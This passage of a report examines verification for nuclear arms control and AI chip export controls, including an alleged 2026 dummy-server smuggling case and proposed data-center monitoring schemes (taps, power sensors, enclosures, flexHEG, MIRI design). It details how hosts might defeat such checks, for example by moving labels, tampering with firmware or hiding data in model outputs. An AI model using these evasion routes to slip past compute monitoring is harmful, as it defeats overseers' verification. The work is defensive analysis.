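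The same method can protect a host from an inspecting party that supplies the equipment. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the inspecting party supply n copies and the host destroy all but two to examine them. It puts the chance of missing a malicious copy at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies. That is correct if the supplier altered exactly two copies. If it altered only one, the chance that this copy survives is 2/n, or 20% for ten copies, and the parties would need 90 copies to reduce it to about 2%.

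### The neutron detectors used under New START

The United States and Russia agreed on one measuring instrument, a neutron detector, for inspecting each other's strategic weapons. Sandia designed the original in the late 1980s for the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, and the parties later approved it for START and New START. According to *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018), the detector became so old that Sandia's staff were calling retired suppliers for spare parts.

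Sandia built a replacement and put it through about 1,000 stress tests. American inspectors rolled one detector down a steep hill in its case, and it still gave accurate readings. Sandia made fewer than 24 sets, each weighing 120 pounds (54 kg), compared with 200 pounds (91 kg) for the old one. The Russians examined the new equipment for 30 days before approving it, and American inspectors had used it in Russia by early 2018.

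Inspectors used the neutron detector to confirm that an object the host had declared non-nuclear was not emitting neutrons as a warhead would. The detector was probably easier to agree on because a low reading reveals nothing about how the host builds its weapons.

Vavrek and colleagues described the authentication as limited. Inspectors checked that the detector responded to a known neutron source, but did little or nothing to test the counter's software for tampering. A counter with a hidden switch that suppressed the count during an inspection could have passed this check. The detectors are good evidence that rivals can accept a simple instrument in each other's facilities, but the stress tests measured only its resistance to rough handling, not to tampering.

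### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996, Russia, the United States and the IAEA began to work out how the agency could verify plutonium and uranium from nuclear weapons. By 2001 their project, the Trilateral Initiative, had produced concepts and equipment but no legal commitment (Shea, 2001, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*).

*Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by the Vienna research center VCDNP, describes the proposed inspection. Equipment behind an information barrier would check whether plutonium was present, which isotopes it contained and how much there was. The parties would seal and monitor the material until the host was ready to convert it to an unclassified form. They would measure it again before and after it went through the conversion plant, which inspectors could not see into.

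An American system developed for the initiative used five computers, four to collect data from the detectors and one to combine the results. Each computer gave the inspecting party more to authenticate, and Thomas Shea named instrument authentication as one of the initiative's unresolved issues.

The project ended before the parties could put their methods into service. After elections in both countries, the new administrations decided, in Shea's words, to "call it a success, and walk away". Scientists continued the technical work and demonstrated a prototype called AVNG in 2009. MacArthur and colleagues considered it only a partial demonstration of joint development.

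In 1998, a test at a Russian weapons laboratory confirmed a fault in a processor used for nuclear measurements. The processor's boards went to the United States for repair, and Russian and American scientists used them to measure plutonium at the Russian laboratory the following year. Under a treaty, the parties would have had to certify and authenticate the boards again after the trip.

### Old processors and simple circuits

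Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that after about 30 years of research, no information barrier had satisfied both parties. They blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. A modern processor has billions of transistors, far too many for either party to check.

One information barrier was built around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped its entire circuit. The processor's designers could hardly have planted a hidden switch for a warhead detector that nobody had yet imagined. Because the processor is so slow, it would also be hard to hide much extra software in it.

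The computer sorts gamma rays by energy into 12 groups and compares the number in each, M, with the number in the template, T:

χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T.

A high total means that the item differs from the template. Kütt and Glaser used radioactive cobalt as the reference item and added a weak cesium source to make the fake. They measured each item 150 times, and the scores were clearly separate. At the count rate they expected in an inspection, a measurement would take two to three minutes.

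The experiment showed that a very simple computer can do the job, but not that the whole device is trustworthy. The device also contained two custom circuit cards and a ready-made high-voltage supply. Manufacturers still produce the 6502, so the parties would have to establish that their chip was old or matched the known circuit. Kütt and Glaser suggested doing this with X-ray microscopy or a check of the chip's age. They reported no attempt by an outside team to alter the device.

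Kowitt and colleagues did without a processor altogether. Their circuit has about 500 separate parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. It works with a neutron beam:

1. A generator fires a pulse of neutrons through the item.
2. Fast neutrons reach the detector before slow ones, so a neutron's arrival time gives its energy.
3. The circuit counts neutrons only during short periods agreed in advance. In one period they have an energy that uranium-235 absorbs strongly, and in another neither uranium isotope has an absorption peak.
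4. Inspectors divide the first count by the second. The more uranium-235 the item contains, the lower the result.

The team tested highly enriched uranium as the genuine item and depleted uranium as the fake. The ratios were 0.372 ± 0.008 and 0.482 ± 0.016, a difference of six standard errors.

A foil in the beam further protects the host's secrets. The host chooses its thickness and doesn't tell the inspectors, so they cannot calculate the item's composition from the counts. They can still compare two items as long as the same foil stays in place. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, demonstrated this idea with molybdenum and tungsten, which are easier for a university to obtain than weapons material. Kowitt and colleagues noted that researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have since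 built on this line of work.

Raw signals that might contain secrets pass through only 15 of the circuit's parts, which makes certification easier. But the detector, its power supply, the cables and the neutron generator also need checking, and Kowitt and colleagues left that for later work. They acknowledged that someone could swap a part at the factory or during shipping. They have not yet tested plutonium, or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The generator's output varied by more than 15% within a single day, and the main result uses only the two days when it was steady.

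### Differential fuzz testing

A random draw provides evidence about a device by letting inspectors examine its copies. Vavrek and colleagues tried to test the device that the host had handled. The inspecting party runs the device with a secret list of random settings before handing it over, repeats the list when it comes back, and compares the results. Programmers call such random inputs "fuzz". Because the method tests the whole system, it can reveal changes to the detector or supporting software that a check of the main program would miss.

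The team used a gamma-ray detector, a small computer and a weak cesium source. Each run consisted of 100 measurements lasting 30 seconds. Radioactive decay is random, so even an unaltered device never gives exactly the same counts twice. For each pair of measurements, the team therefore calculated

score = (1/1,024) × Σ (before − after)² / (before + after),

adding up the differences over 1,024 energy channels. If only chance separates the two measurements, the score is about 1. A score above a set threshold in any of the 100 pairs counts as an alarm.

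In the first experiment, the altered device added 10% to its counts between 2 and 3 p.m., the hour of an imagined inspection. This would have hidden the removal of a tenth of a warhead's nuclear material. The random settings included clock times from 1 to 4 p.m., so about a third of them triggered the alteration. Of the 100 measurements, 38 raised an alarm at a threshold of 2. None did when the team repeated the same settings on an unaltered device.

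In the second experiment, the altered device pushed its total count toward the number inspectors would expect. Random detector settings changed the true total, so the alteration acted even when no fake warhead was present. With the threshold at 4, the altered device raised 70 alarms. The unaltered device raised one, perhaps because the detector had just started up. Under the team's rule, that one alarm would have been enough to accuse an honest host.

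The team had written both alterations itself and chosen settings that would trigger them. The clock times came from a three-hour range. If they had come from a whole year, 100 measurements would have had only about a 1% chance of hitting any given hour. Vavrek and colleagues warned that an alteration might activate only in the presence of uranium or plutonium, so a test with cesium would never trigger it. A host might also undo the alteration before returning the device, so the inspecting party has to take it back immediately after the measurement.

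Vavrek and colleagues suggested using the method for equipment that inspectors leave in locked cabinets and now protect with seals and cameras. Temperature would be a problem there, because the detector's readings shift as it warms or cools. The team made its two runs in the same place within a few hours. Over a three-month gap, ordinary changes might look like tampering, or inspectors might have to set the threshold so high that they missed real tampering. The method is also less useful for an information barrier that displays only a light or two, because there is little output to compare.

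### Exercises between friendly states

The United Kingdom and Norway began working together in 2007 on an information barrier that a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons could both trust. The first prototype detected cobalt as a stand-in for weapons material. The second was designed to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. It used an ordinary 8-bit microcontroller, and the project published the software and circuit diagrams. Kütt and Glaser still classed it among the systems with relatively complex hardware or software.

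The two countries also practiced the inspection itself. The UK Government (2010) reported on a June 2009 exercise in Norway in which inspectors made a monitoring visit under managed access, meaning the host controlled what they could see and do.

Sweden and the United States joined them in a group called the Quad. In October 2017 the Quad held LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former British weapons base, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) and Hiroshima for Peace's *Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions*. The four governments called it the first multilateral exercise in verifying nuclear disarmament. Sandia National Laboratories' *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS* (2016) describes the plan to use realistic stand-ins for weapons. The Quad later said that the players had tracked items through storage and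 transport and tried equipment for checking whether the site's declaration was complete.

Benz, Allen and colleagues reported in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019) that the multinational inspection team succeeded in the simulation and that states with and without nuclear weapons could both contribute. But Vavrek and colleagues noted that the exercise focused more on verification than on authentication.

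The Quad turned to authentication in June 2022 at Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. *2022 Data Authentication Demonstration* (Brotz, Connolly and colleagues, 2023) describes how one of the other three countries, playing the inspecting party, supplied an electronic fiber-optic seal. The plant put the seal through certification, and the participants studied how this affected the inspecting party's trust in the seal's data. According to *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019), the seal protects its data in much the same way as an NGSS camera.

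Y-12 and the inspecting party had to deal with a real certification procedure, which makes this a better test than a tabletop discussion. But the seal came from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, so the plant had much less reason to suspect a hidden recorder than if a Russian laboratory had designed it.

Exercises like these help reveal practical problems, such as a procedure that takes too long or a safety rule that keeps out a necessary tool. Other groups have continued them. In April 2022, Germany and France ran a dismantlement exercise at Jülich for the IPNDV, an international partnership of more than 25 states, using more advanced equipment than in their first exercise in 2019.

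Exercises between allies provide little evidence about how a hostile host would behave. Allies playing the host don't have years to prepare, a weapons program to hide, or a government that will punish them for letting inspectors win. They may also accept equipment that they would refuse from a rival. MacArthur and colleagues explicitly left out the case of a party that is not committed to the agreement. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* warned about the show of security, which participants in a cooperative exercise can easily mistake for real protection.

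An exercise could be more realistic if the organizers secretly ordered a few members of the host team to cheat and gave them money, several months to prepare, and copies of the equipment. The inspectors would not know whether anyone was cheating, so the organizers could also count false accusations. If the cheats succeeded, the parties could fix the weakness before a treaty. As with red-team tests of seals, the cheats' failure would not show that a government would fail too.

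## Serial numbers and the dummy-server case in AI chip controls

In exercises between allies, the host has little reason to cheat. In a New York criminal case, by contrast, people with a great deal of money at stake allegedly used thousands of fake servers to convince inspectors that the real ones were still in a warehouse.

The case arises from US export controls, which prohibit anyone from sending the most advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China or Hong Kong without a license from the Department of Commerce. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can visit foreign buyers after a sale to check that they still have the goods. These controls are not a treaty, but the buyer is in much the same position as a host, and BIS acts as the inspecting party.

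### What prosecutors allege

On March 19, 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men associated with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California server maker. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

The US Department of Justice's press release from the same day, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of an unnamed company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for the company's own use. The servers allegedly went to that company through Taiwan, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

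The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of them went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone. The number of diverted servers is less clear, because an FBI official spoke of hundreds while the release describes thousands of dummies.

The dummies were non-working replicas. The defendants allegedly displayed them where the buyer was supposed to be storing its purchases, including at a rented warehouse during a Supermicro audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes.

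*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, reports that Supermicro's compliance staff put some shipments on hold and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-center space for its servers.

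### Pleas and denials

Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars*. On October 8, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts under a deal with prosecutors. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists the counts as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The court will sentence him in September 2027.

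Liaw still denies the charges. His trial was due to start in November 2026, but the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang had not appeared in court by October, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

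Sun's guilty plea on the four counts does not establish what Liaw or Chang did or knew, and no jury has yet heard the evidence.

Supermicro is not a defendant. It said the alleged conduct broke its rules, and its chief executive called the company a victim. In August 2026 it announced that an investigation led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company gave few details of the findings (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). In November, Singapore's government complained of "limited cooperation" from Supermicro in a separate investigation. The company replied that it had responded to every request (The Straits Times, *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*).

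### Why a matching label proved so little

Manufacturers put serial labels on servers to manage stock and repairs, not to resist an adversary. A working seal needs an identity, a change that is hard to undo, a trusted record and a sound procedure. The labels had only a weak identity and a record to compare it with.

The serial number identified a server, but it was on a sticker on the case or box, and nothing tied it to the chips, which were the reason for smuggling the server. If the allegations are true, the stickers were also moved intact. An adhesive seal that tears on removal would have made the transfer harder, but Johnston's team defeated many seals of that kind. Even an intact seal does not show what was in the box when it was sealed.

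The record was probably the strongest part of the system, because a manufacturer knows which serial numbers it has shipped. Investigators can also get such records without relying on the buyer. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that, in a separate investigation, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records a month before officers visited Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that denies wrongdoing. But an accurate list is of little use if the host can put the listed serial numbers on other machines.

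Inspectors could not tell a working server from a good replica by checking labels and outward appearance. Storing the servers in a warehouse also gave the buyer an excuse for keeping them switched off. An inspector might still have asked why a company would spend $2.5 billion on servers and leave so many in boxes.

Serial numbers were better suited to START than to chip export controls. START inspectors were looking for an extra missile with a duplicate or unlisted number. Export inspectors are looking for a missing server, and the host can hide its absence with any convincing dummy that carries the right number.

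Prosecutors allege that the host also had help from inside the manufacturer. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) cited another allegation, that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They recommended that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet against a list submitted in advance, test whether equipment works, and examine labels for signs of removal.

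### What one discovered case can establish

Sun's guilty plea is good evidence that someone tried this kind of deception. The method was also cheap compared with the value of the servers sold. If there were 5,000 replicas at $1,000 each (both invented figures), they would have cost $5 million, or 0.2% of that value.

The evidence that the replicas fooled anyone is more limited. Their alleged reuse in December suggests that the company's audit in August had not exposed them, so they could evidently pass a label check. But if the auditor was "friendly", the August result is weak evidence of how convincing the replicas were. The Justice Department described the December display as an attempt to pass the government's inspection and did not claim that it succeeded.

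The case also does not show how common dummy servers are. In a joint statement on November 16, 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling. That count includes only discovered cases and covers smuggling by any method. The total number of schemes depends on what share investigators find, which cannot be determined from the investigations alone. If they find half, six discoveries would imply about 12 schemes. If they find one in ten, the total would be about 60.

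### Making the chip prove its identity

Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key, which gives inspectors something better than a label to check. Avellar and Grunewald suggested using serial numbers as a first screen and then powering on chips to confirm their identity cryptographically. A check could work as follows:

1. The inspector picks a server at random and has it switched on.
2. The inspector's computer sends each chip a random number that it has never used before.
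3. The chip signs the number with its private key.
4. The computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's record of that chip's public key.
5. The inspector compares the chip's identity with the export record.

A replica cannot produce the signature because it has no key. A recording of an earlier reply would not work either, because the number is new each time. The NGSS surveillance camera protects its pictures with the same kind of signature. Some chips derive their keys from a physically unclonable function instead of storing them.

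Testing a small sample of servers is enough to expose a large diversion. If a tenth of the servers in a warehouse are replicas, an inspector who switches on 29 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one replica. If only 1% are replicas, the chance falls to 25%. The inspector has to choose the servers, because the host would offer real ones.

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledged that testing servers takes more time and resources than reading labels, but did not estimate the cost. Someone has to unpack heavy machines and connect them to a suitable power supply, which a warehouse may not have. If unpacking and testing took half an hour per server, 29 servers would take one team about two working days.

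A valid signature shows that the genuine chip produced it, unless someone has extracted the chip's key. It doesn't prove that the chip is inside the machine in front of the inspector, because a replica with a hidden network connection could pass the question to the real chip in another country. The inspector therefore has to isolate the machine from outside networks or measure how quickly it replies. The result also applies only to the day of the visit. Afterwards, the host could ship the server to China undetected unless a seal, camera or later check covered it.

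### Asking for chips at random

Avellar and Grunewald also proposed that owners send chips to inspectors. BIS would keep a central register of chips and their owners, draw serial numbers at random, and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the selected chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check the chip and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or an inspection.

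The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. If an owner has secretly sent away a tenth of its chips and cannot get any of them back in time, 30 requests for randomly chosen chips have a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip.

Honest owners will sometimes miss the deadline too. If couriers delivered 2% of honest returns late, there would be a 45% chance of at least one late arrival in 30 requests. That is a good reason to respond to a late chip with a question rather than a penalty.

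Removing chips should not disrupt a data center much. Avellar and Grunewald cited a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff already replaced about five a year (0.45%) because of faults. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve while it held the originals. The larger costs would be the register, secure storage and trained staff at embassies. Avellar and Grunewald suggested starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

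Those countries are also close to China, which weakens the deadline. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler with a cooperative customer might get one chip back within 48 hours. Recovering 30 from working servers at once would be much harder, so BIS would do better to send its requests in batches.

Avellar and Grunewald warned that an owner could move a serial number to another chip or submit a replica. An embassy that only read the label would have the same weakness as the warehouse check, so it would need equipment to power on the chip and verify its key.

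### Timing a chip's reply

A chip that is running and connected to the internet can show roughly where it is without anybody visiting or moving it. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,200 km, since the signal travels both ways. That rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, from which a reply would take at least 17 milliseconds, or at least 26 through ordinary optical fiber, where light is slower.

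A slow reply is much less informative. A reply after 60 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from a data center across the strait in Malaysia with a congested connection. If the chip takes 5 milliseconds to sign and the inspecting party cannot safely subtract that time, the possible distance grows by 750 km.

Avellar and Grunewald noted that a host could lengthen the delay to obscure a chip's location or use unusually fast connections to make it seem closer. If ordinary internet traffic from Shenzhen takes 50 milliseconds and the inspecting party accepts anything under 40, a chip there could pass by using a direct line that takes 30. Setting the limit by the speed of light prevents this but requires more landmarks, because each one can be used to verify only chips fairly close to it. Anyone who controlled a landmark could also falsify its measurements.

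The method is cheap compared with the trade it would monitor. Avellar and Grunewald cite earlier estimates by Brass and Aarne that the chip software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on location checks based on the same principle. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported AI chips but would not prescribe this method.

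Timing does not work on chips in transit or in storage, where the Southeast Asian buyer claimed to have its servers. A rule could close part of that gap by requiring every chip to report from its declared location within, say, 60 days of delivery. Under such a rule, thousands of servers that never reported would have attracted attention long before anyone read their labels, although the smugglers would still have had 60 days to move them.

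The checks would therefore catch different things:

| Check | Replicas in a warehouse | Real chips moved after the check | Chips in the right place but used remotely by a banned customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading labels | Missed if the numbers match | Missed until the next visit | Missed |
| Powering on a sample | Found if the sample includes one | Missed until the next visit | Missed |
| Random returns | Found if the request names a missing chip | Found unless the owner can bring it back in time | Missed |
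| Timing replies | Found only if chips must report by a deadline | Found if the chip stops answering or answers too slowly | Missed |

Avellar and Grunewald rated on-site inspections, random returns and timing as highly effective, meaning difficult to evade even for well-resourced groups linked to a state. They based these ratings on judgment rather than tests. The rating for on-site inspections is hard to accept unless inspectors do more than read labels, and the rating for timing assumes that chips are online and their keys are secure. BIS could test all three methods by hiring a team to hide a few registered chips, supply replicas in their place, and try to get the replicas past inspectors who do not know which sites are part of the test.

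## Proposals for seals and sensors in data centers

A treaty might forbid states to train AI models above a certain size, or to run models that have not passed agreed safety tests. Because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, inspectors cannot verify compliance just by confirming that every chip is in its declared place. Several research groups have therefore proposed monitoring data centers with equipment that resembles the IAEA's. Their work is mostly design studies, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

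### Cameras and power sensors

Cameras would record who opens a rack (a cabinet of servers) and what they remove. Avellar and Grunewald proposed fixed cameras for checking exported chips by video, citing the IAEA's cameras and those that UN inspectors once operated remotely at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. Their main worry was software that generates a false video feed while inspectors watch. To counter this, they suggested overlapping views and cryptographic identification, which nuclear cameras can also have, and asking staff to do something unscripted on camera. Cameras that meet the IAEA's standard are not sold commercially. Avellar and Grunewald rated video inspections as medium in effectiveness, below in-person visits.

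A camera cannot show what a chip is computing, but a power meter can give a rough idea of how much it is computing. Baker and colleagues would use power meters and other analog sensors to compare a data center's total activity with the work the host has declared:

unexplained power = measured power − power the declared work should need.

A data center might have 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common AI chips, each drawing a kilowatt. If its declared work should need 90 megawatts but the meter reads 100, the unexplained power is enough to run 10,000 GPUs. But predicting the power is difficult, because the same task can use different amounts depending on how efficiently it runs. If the prediction is accurate only to within 5%, about 4,500 GPUs could do undeclared work without pushing the total outside the expected range. An error that large could hide the violations that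 Baker and colleagues want to detect, which use thousands of chips for several months.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. The simplest kind is a piece of fused glass fiber that splits the light in two, with no electronics in which anyone could hide a function. If the copy went straight to inspectors, they would see customers' messages and the company's models. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that gives them only short digests of the data, like those an NGSS camera calculates from its pictures. It would sit between the data center and the outside world and work as follows:

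1. All data entering or leaving the data center passes through the device.
2. The device overwrites unimportant details of how the data is packaged and evens out its timing, since the host could hide a message in either. Both parties contribute to any random numbers it needs, so neither can choose them.
3. It calculates a digest of the contents of each group of data packets and sends the inspecting party only the digests.
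4. A splitter gives the host the same digests. The host recalculates them to make sure that nothing else is leaving.
5. The host stores the original data.
6. Later, the inspecting party picks digests at random. The host has to supply the matching data to a secure computer, which checks it and repeats the computation that the host says produced it.

The host cannot rewrite its records afterward, because altered data would no longer match the digests. Cankaya and colleagues calculated that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing a host that has misreported 0.1% of its records, no matter how much data the center handles. But if the host needs to hide only 1,000 records among a billion, the same number of checks has about a 0.3% chance of picking one.

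The largest leak that Cankaya and colleagues expected to remain is in the AI model's answers. Models choose their words partly at random, and tiny rounding differences can change the result when another computer repeats the work. An inspecting party that tolerates such differences leaves the host some freedom to hide data in the answers. Cankaya and colleagues put this at about 0.1 bits per token, a word or piece of a word. For 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to

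200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

At this rate, a host could send out a one-terabyte model in 2.3 days, assuming that every GPU is busy and the host controls all the answers. Making the computations exactly repeatable would remedy this, because the inspecting party would not need to tolerate any difference.

### Enclosures for AI hardware

A tamper-indicating enclosure could surround a single chip, a server or a whole rack. According to Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a larger enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit a particular chip, but staff have to open it more often, and a single break-in gives access to more chips.

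They also distinguished enclosures that only show tampering from those that respond to it by erasing secrets or permanently disabling the chip. Evidence of tampering is enough if inspectors visit regularly and want to know how the host has used the chips. An enclosure has to respond by itself if the agreement also limits what the host can do with the chips after breaking in.

Petrie and Aarne found four sealed devices on sale with the highest rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. These devices protect small processors, whereas one Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, as much as a small room heater. Air or liquid has to carry that heat out through the enclosure. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggested metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path to the inside, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam. For liquid cooling, a closed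 loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside. The anti-tamper radio tests on a working server showed that fans and changing temperatures also make tampering harder to detect.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues based their design on existing research and 18 expert interviews. They split the problem in two: checking that the host's declared computing follows the rules, and checking that there is no undeclared computing. They then described six sources of evidence, any one of which could in principle verify an agreement if fully developed:

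| Layer | What it could show | Weakness that Baker and colleagues noted |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | What each chip has run | Untrusted suppliers; some existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips |
| Power and other analog sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
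| Whistleblower programs | Any kind of violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in their accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Chip makers would supply the first layer. Both parties would examine the taps and sensors beforehand. To protect the host's secrets, a small computer cluster guarded by both parties would analyze the data and release only the conclusions.

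The main attraction of the scheme is that no single layer has to be perfect. If each had an independent 30% chance of revealing a violation, the six together would have an 88% chance. But Baker and colleagues called the layers only "largely independent". Taps and power sensors may both rely on the same guarded cluster, and the three layers that depend on people could fail together if the government involves only a few loyal staff in the violation. If the technical layers worked or failed as one, and the human layers did too, the six would amount to two independent layers, and the chance of detection would fall to 51%.

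Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, and concluded from these designs on paper that states could eventually become confident in such a system. They wrote that hosts will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and that the human layers could be ready first.

### A processor that checks the rules

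The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would build the inspector's checks into the hardware. Petrie and Aarne described it in a study for ARIA, a British government research agency. A small "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip would monitor what the chip does, check it against agreed rules, and sign a certificate that the host had complied. The host's data would never leave the enclosure, and the inspecting party would see only the certificate.

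In the version that Petrie and Aarne considered most robust, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a component that the guarantee processor can read, so the processor doesn't have to rely on the chip's own reports of its activity. The chip manufacturer could build in this component, or another company could supply it as a replacement for the network card. Both parties would need to be sure that the processor had no hidden functions. Petrie and Aarne suggested publishing the design and scanning randomly selected chips, or fitting three processors from different makers and using the majority result.

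Someone who got inside the enclosure unnoticed could give the processor false measurements or steal the key that signs its certificates. Petrie and Aarne thought that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, at an unknown cost per device, but they expected it would be difficult to do this to a large share of a data center's chips without being noticed. If each opening had a 1% chance of discovery, a host that opened 500 enclosures would have a more than 99% chance of being caught. As with seals, this assumes that the chances are independent.

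Another risk is that an enclosure designed to disable its chip could do so after a false alarm. If each of 100,000 chips had its own enclosure and each enclosure gave a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average, the host would lose about 100 chips a year without having done anything wrong.

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large data centers by 2027 at an added cost of perhaps 1% to 2%, or 5% if regulations required it. But they estimated that the built-in version would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work, with one to four years to change the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in advanced AI development. If work started in January 2027, that would happen between late 2030 and late 2034. Equipment added to existing chips could be ready sooner, but a host could detach it more easily.

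### Monitoring without shared trust in chips

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. It assumes that neither party will trust a processor the other has made, even after inspecting it, so its design needs no new AI chips and no processor that both parties trust.

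Network taps would send the inspecting party digests, much as in the gateway design. Randomly chosen records would go to a secure room inside the host's own data center. The room would hold at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting party and one by a third party. Each group would receive the same records, repeat the computation and check whether it broke the rules. A result could leave the room only if all the groups agreed. The parties would connect the computers with fiber splitters and one-way links, which are simple enough for both sides to examine.

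Cankaya considered seals, cameras and physically unclonable functions helpful, but not sufficient against a highly capable state. The inspecting party would also have to continuously monitor who enters the data center, which devices they touch, the cables of its own equipment and the perimeter, possibly with guards. Seals let inspectors leave the site in nuclear verification, but a data center would need people or monitoring equipment guarding it all the time.

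Guards would cost little compared with an AI data center. Keeping four on duty around the clock takes about 20 people, who would cost $3 million a year at an assumed $150,000 each. MIRI priced a rack of 72 GPUs at $4 million, so 100,000 GPUs would cost about $5.6 billion. A host may object much more to admitting foreign guards than to paying for them.

The monitoring has to ensure that data can leave only through the tapped cables. If the host has another connection, the digests can all be correct and still leave out the forbidden work. The secure room is a risk for the host because it contains both the inspecting party's computers and the host's secrets. Cankaya noted that a leak of even a few bits could matter.

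A cheating host also has to stay hidden every time, since the inspecting party needs to catch it only once. Cankaya acknowledged that the host could practice on a copy of the system first. He also noted that a failed check could come from a faulty computer, so the parties would need an agreed procedure for telling faults from cheating.

| | Six layers | FlexHEG | MIRI design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the devices | Chip makers, and makers of taps and sensors that both parties examine | The chip maker or another company, to a published design | Each party supplies its own computers, with a third party's as a check |
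| How the host's secrets are protected | A guarded cluster releases only conclusions | The check takes place inside the enclosure | Inspectors get digests, and the data stays in the host's building |
| What must not fail | The guarded cluster, if several layers depend on it | The enclosure and the signing key | The monitoring that prevents a second way out |
| How soon | "Eventually", after much more research | 3.7 to 7.9 years if built into chips | Weeks or months, as a goal |
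| Added cost | No overall estimate | 1% to 2%, as a goal | Below 10% and ideally below 1%, as a goal |

The MIRI design looks fastest, but Cankaya set its timetable as a requirement rather than estimating it from building the system. The paper's open questions still include how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

### Closing the other ways out

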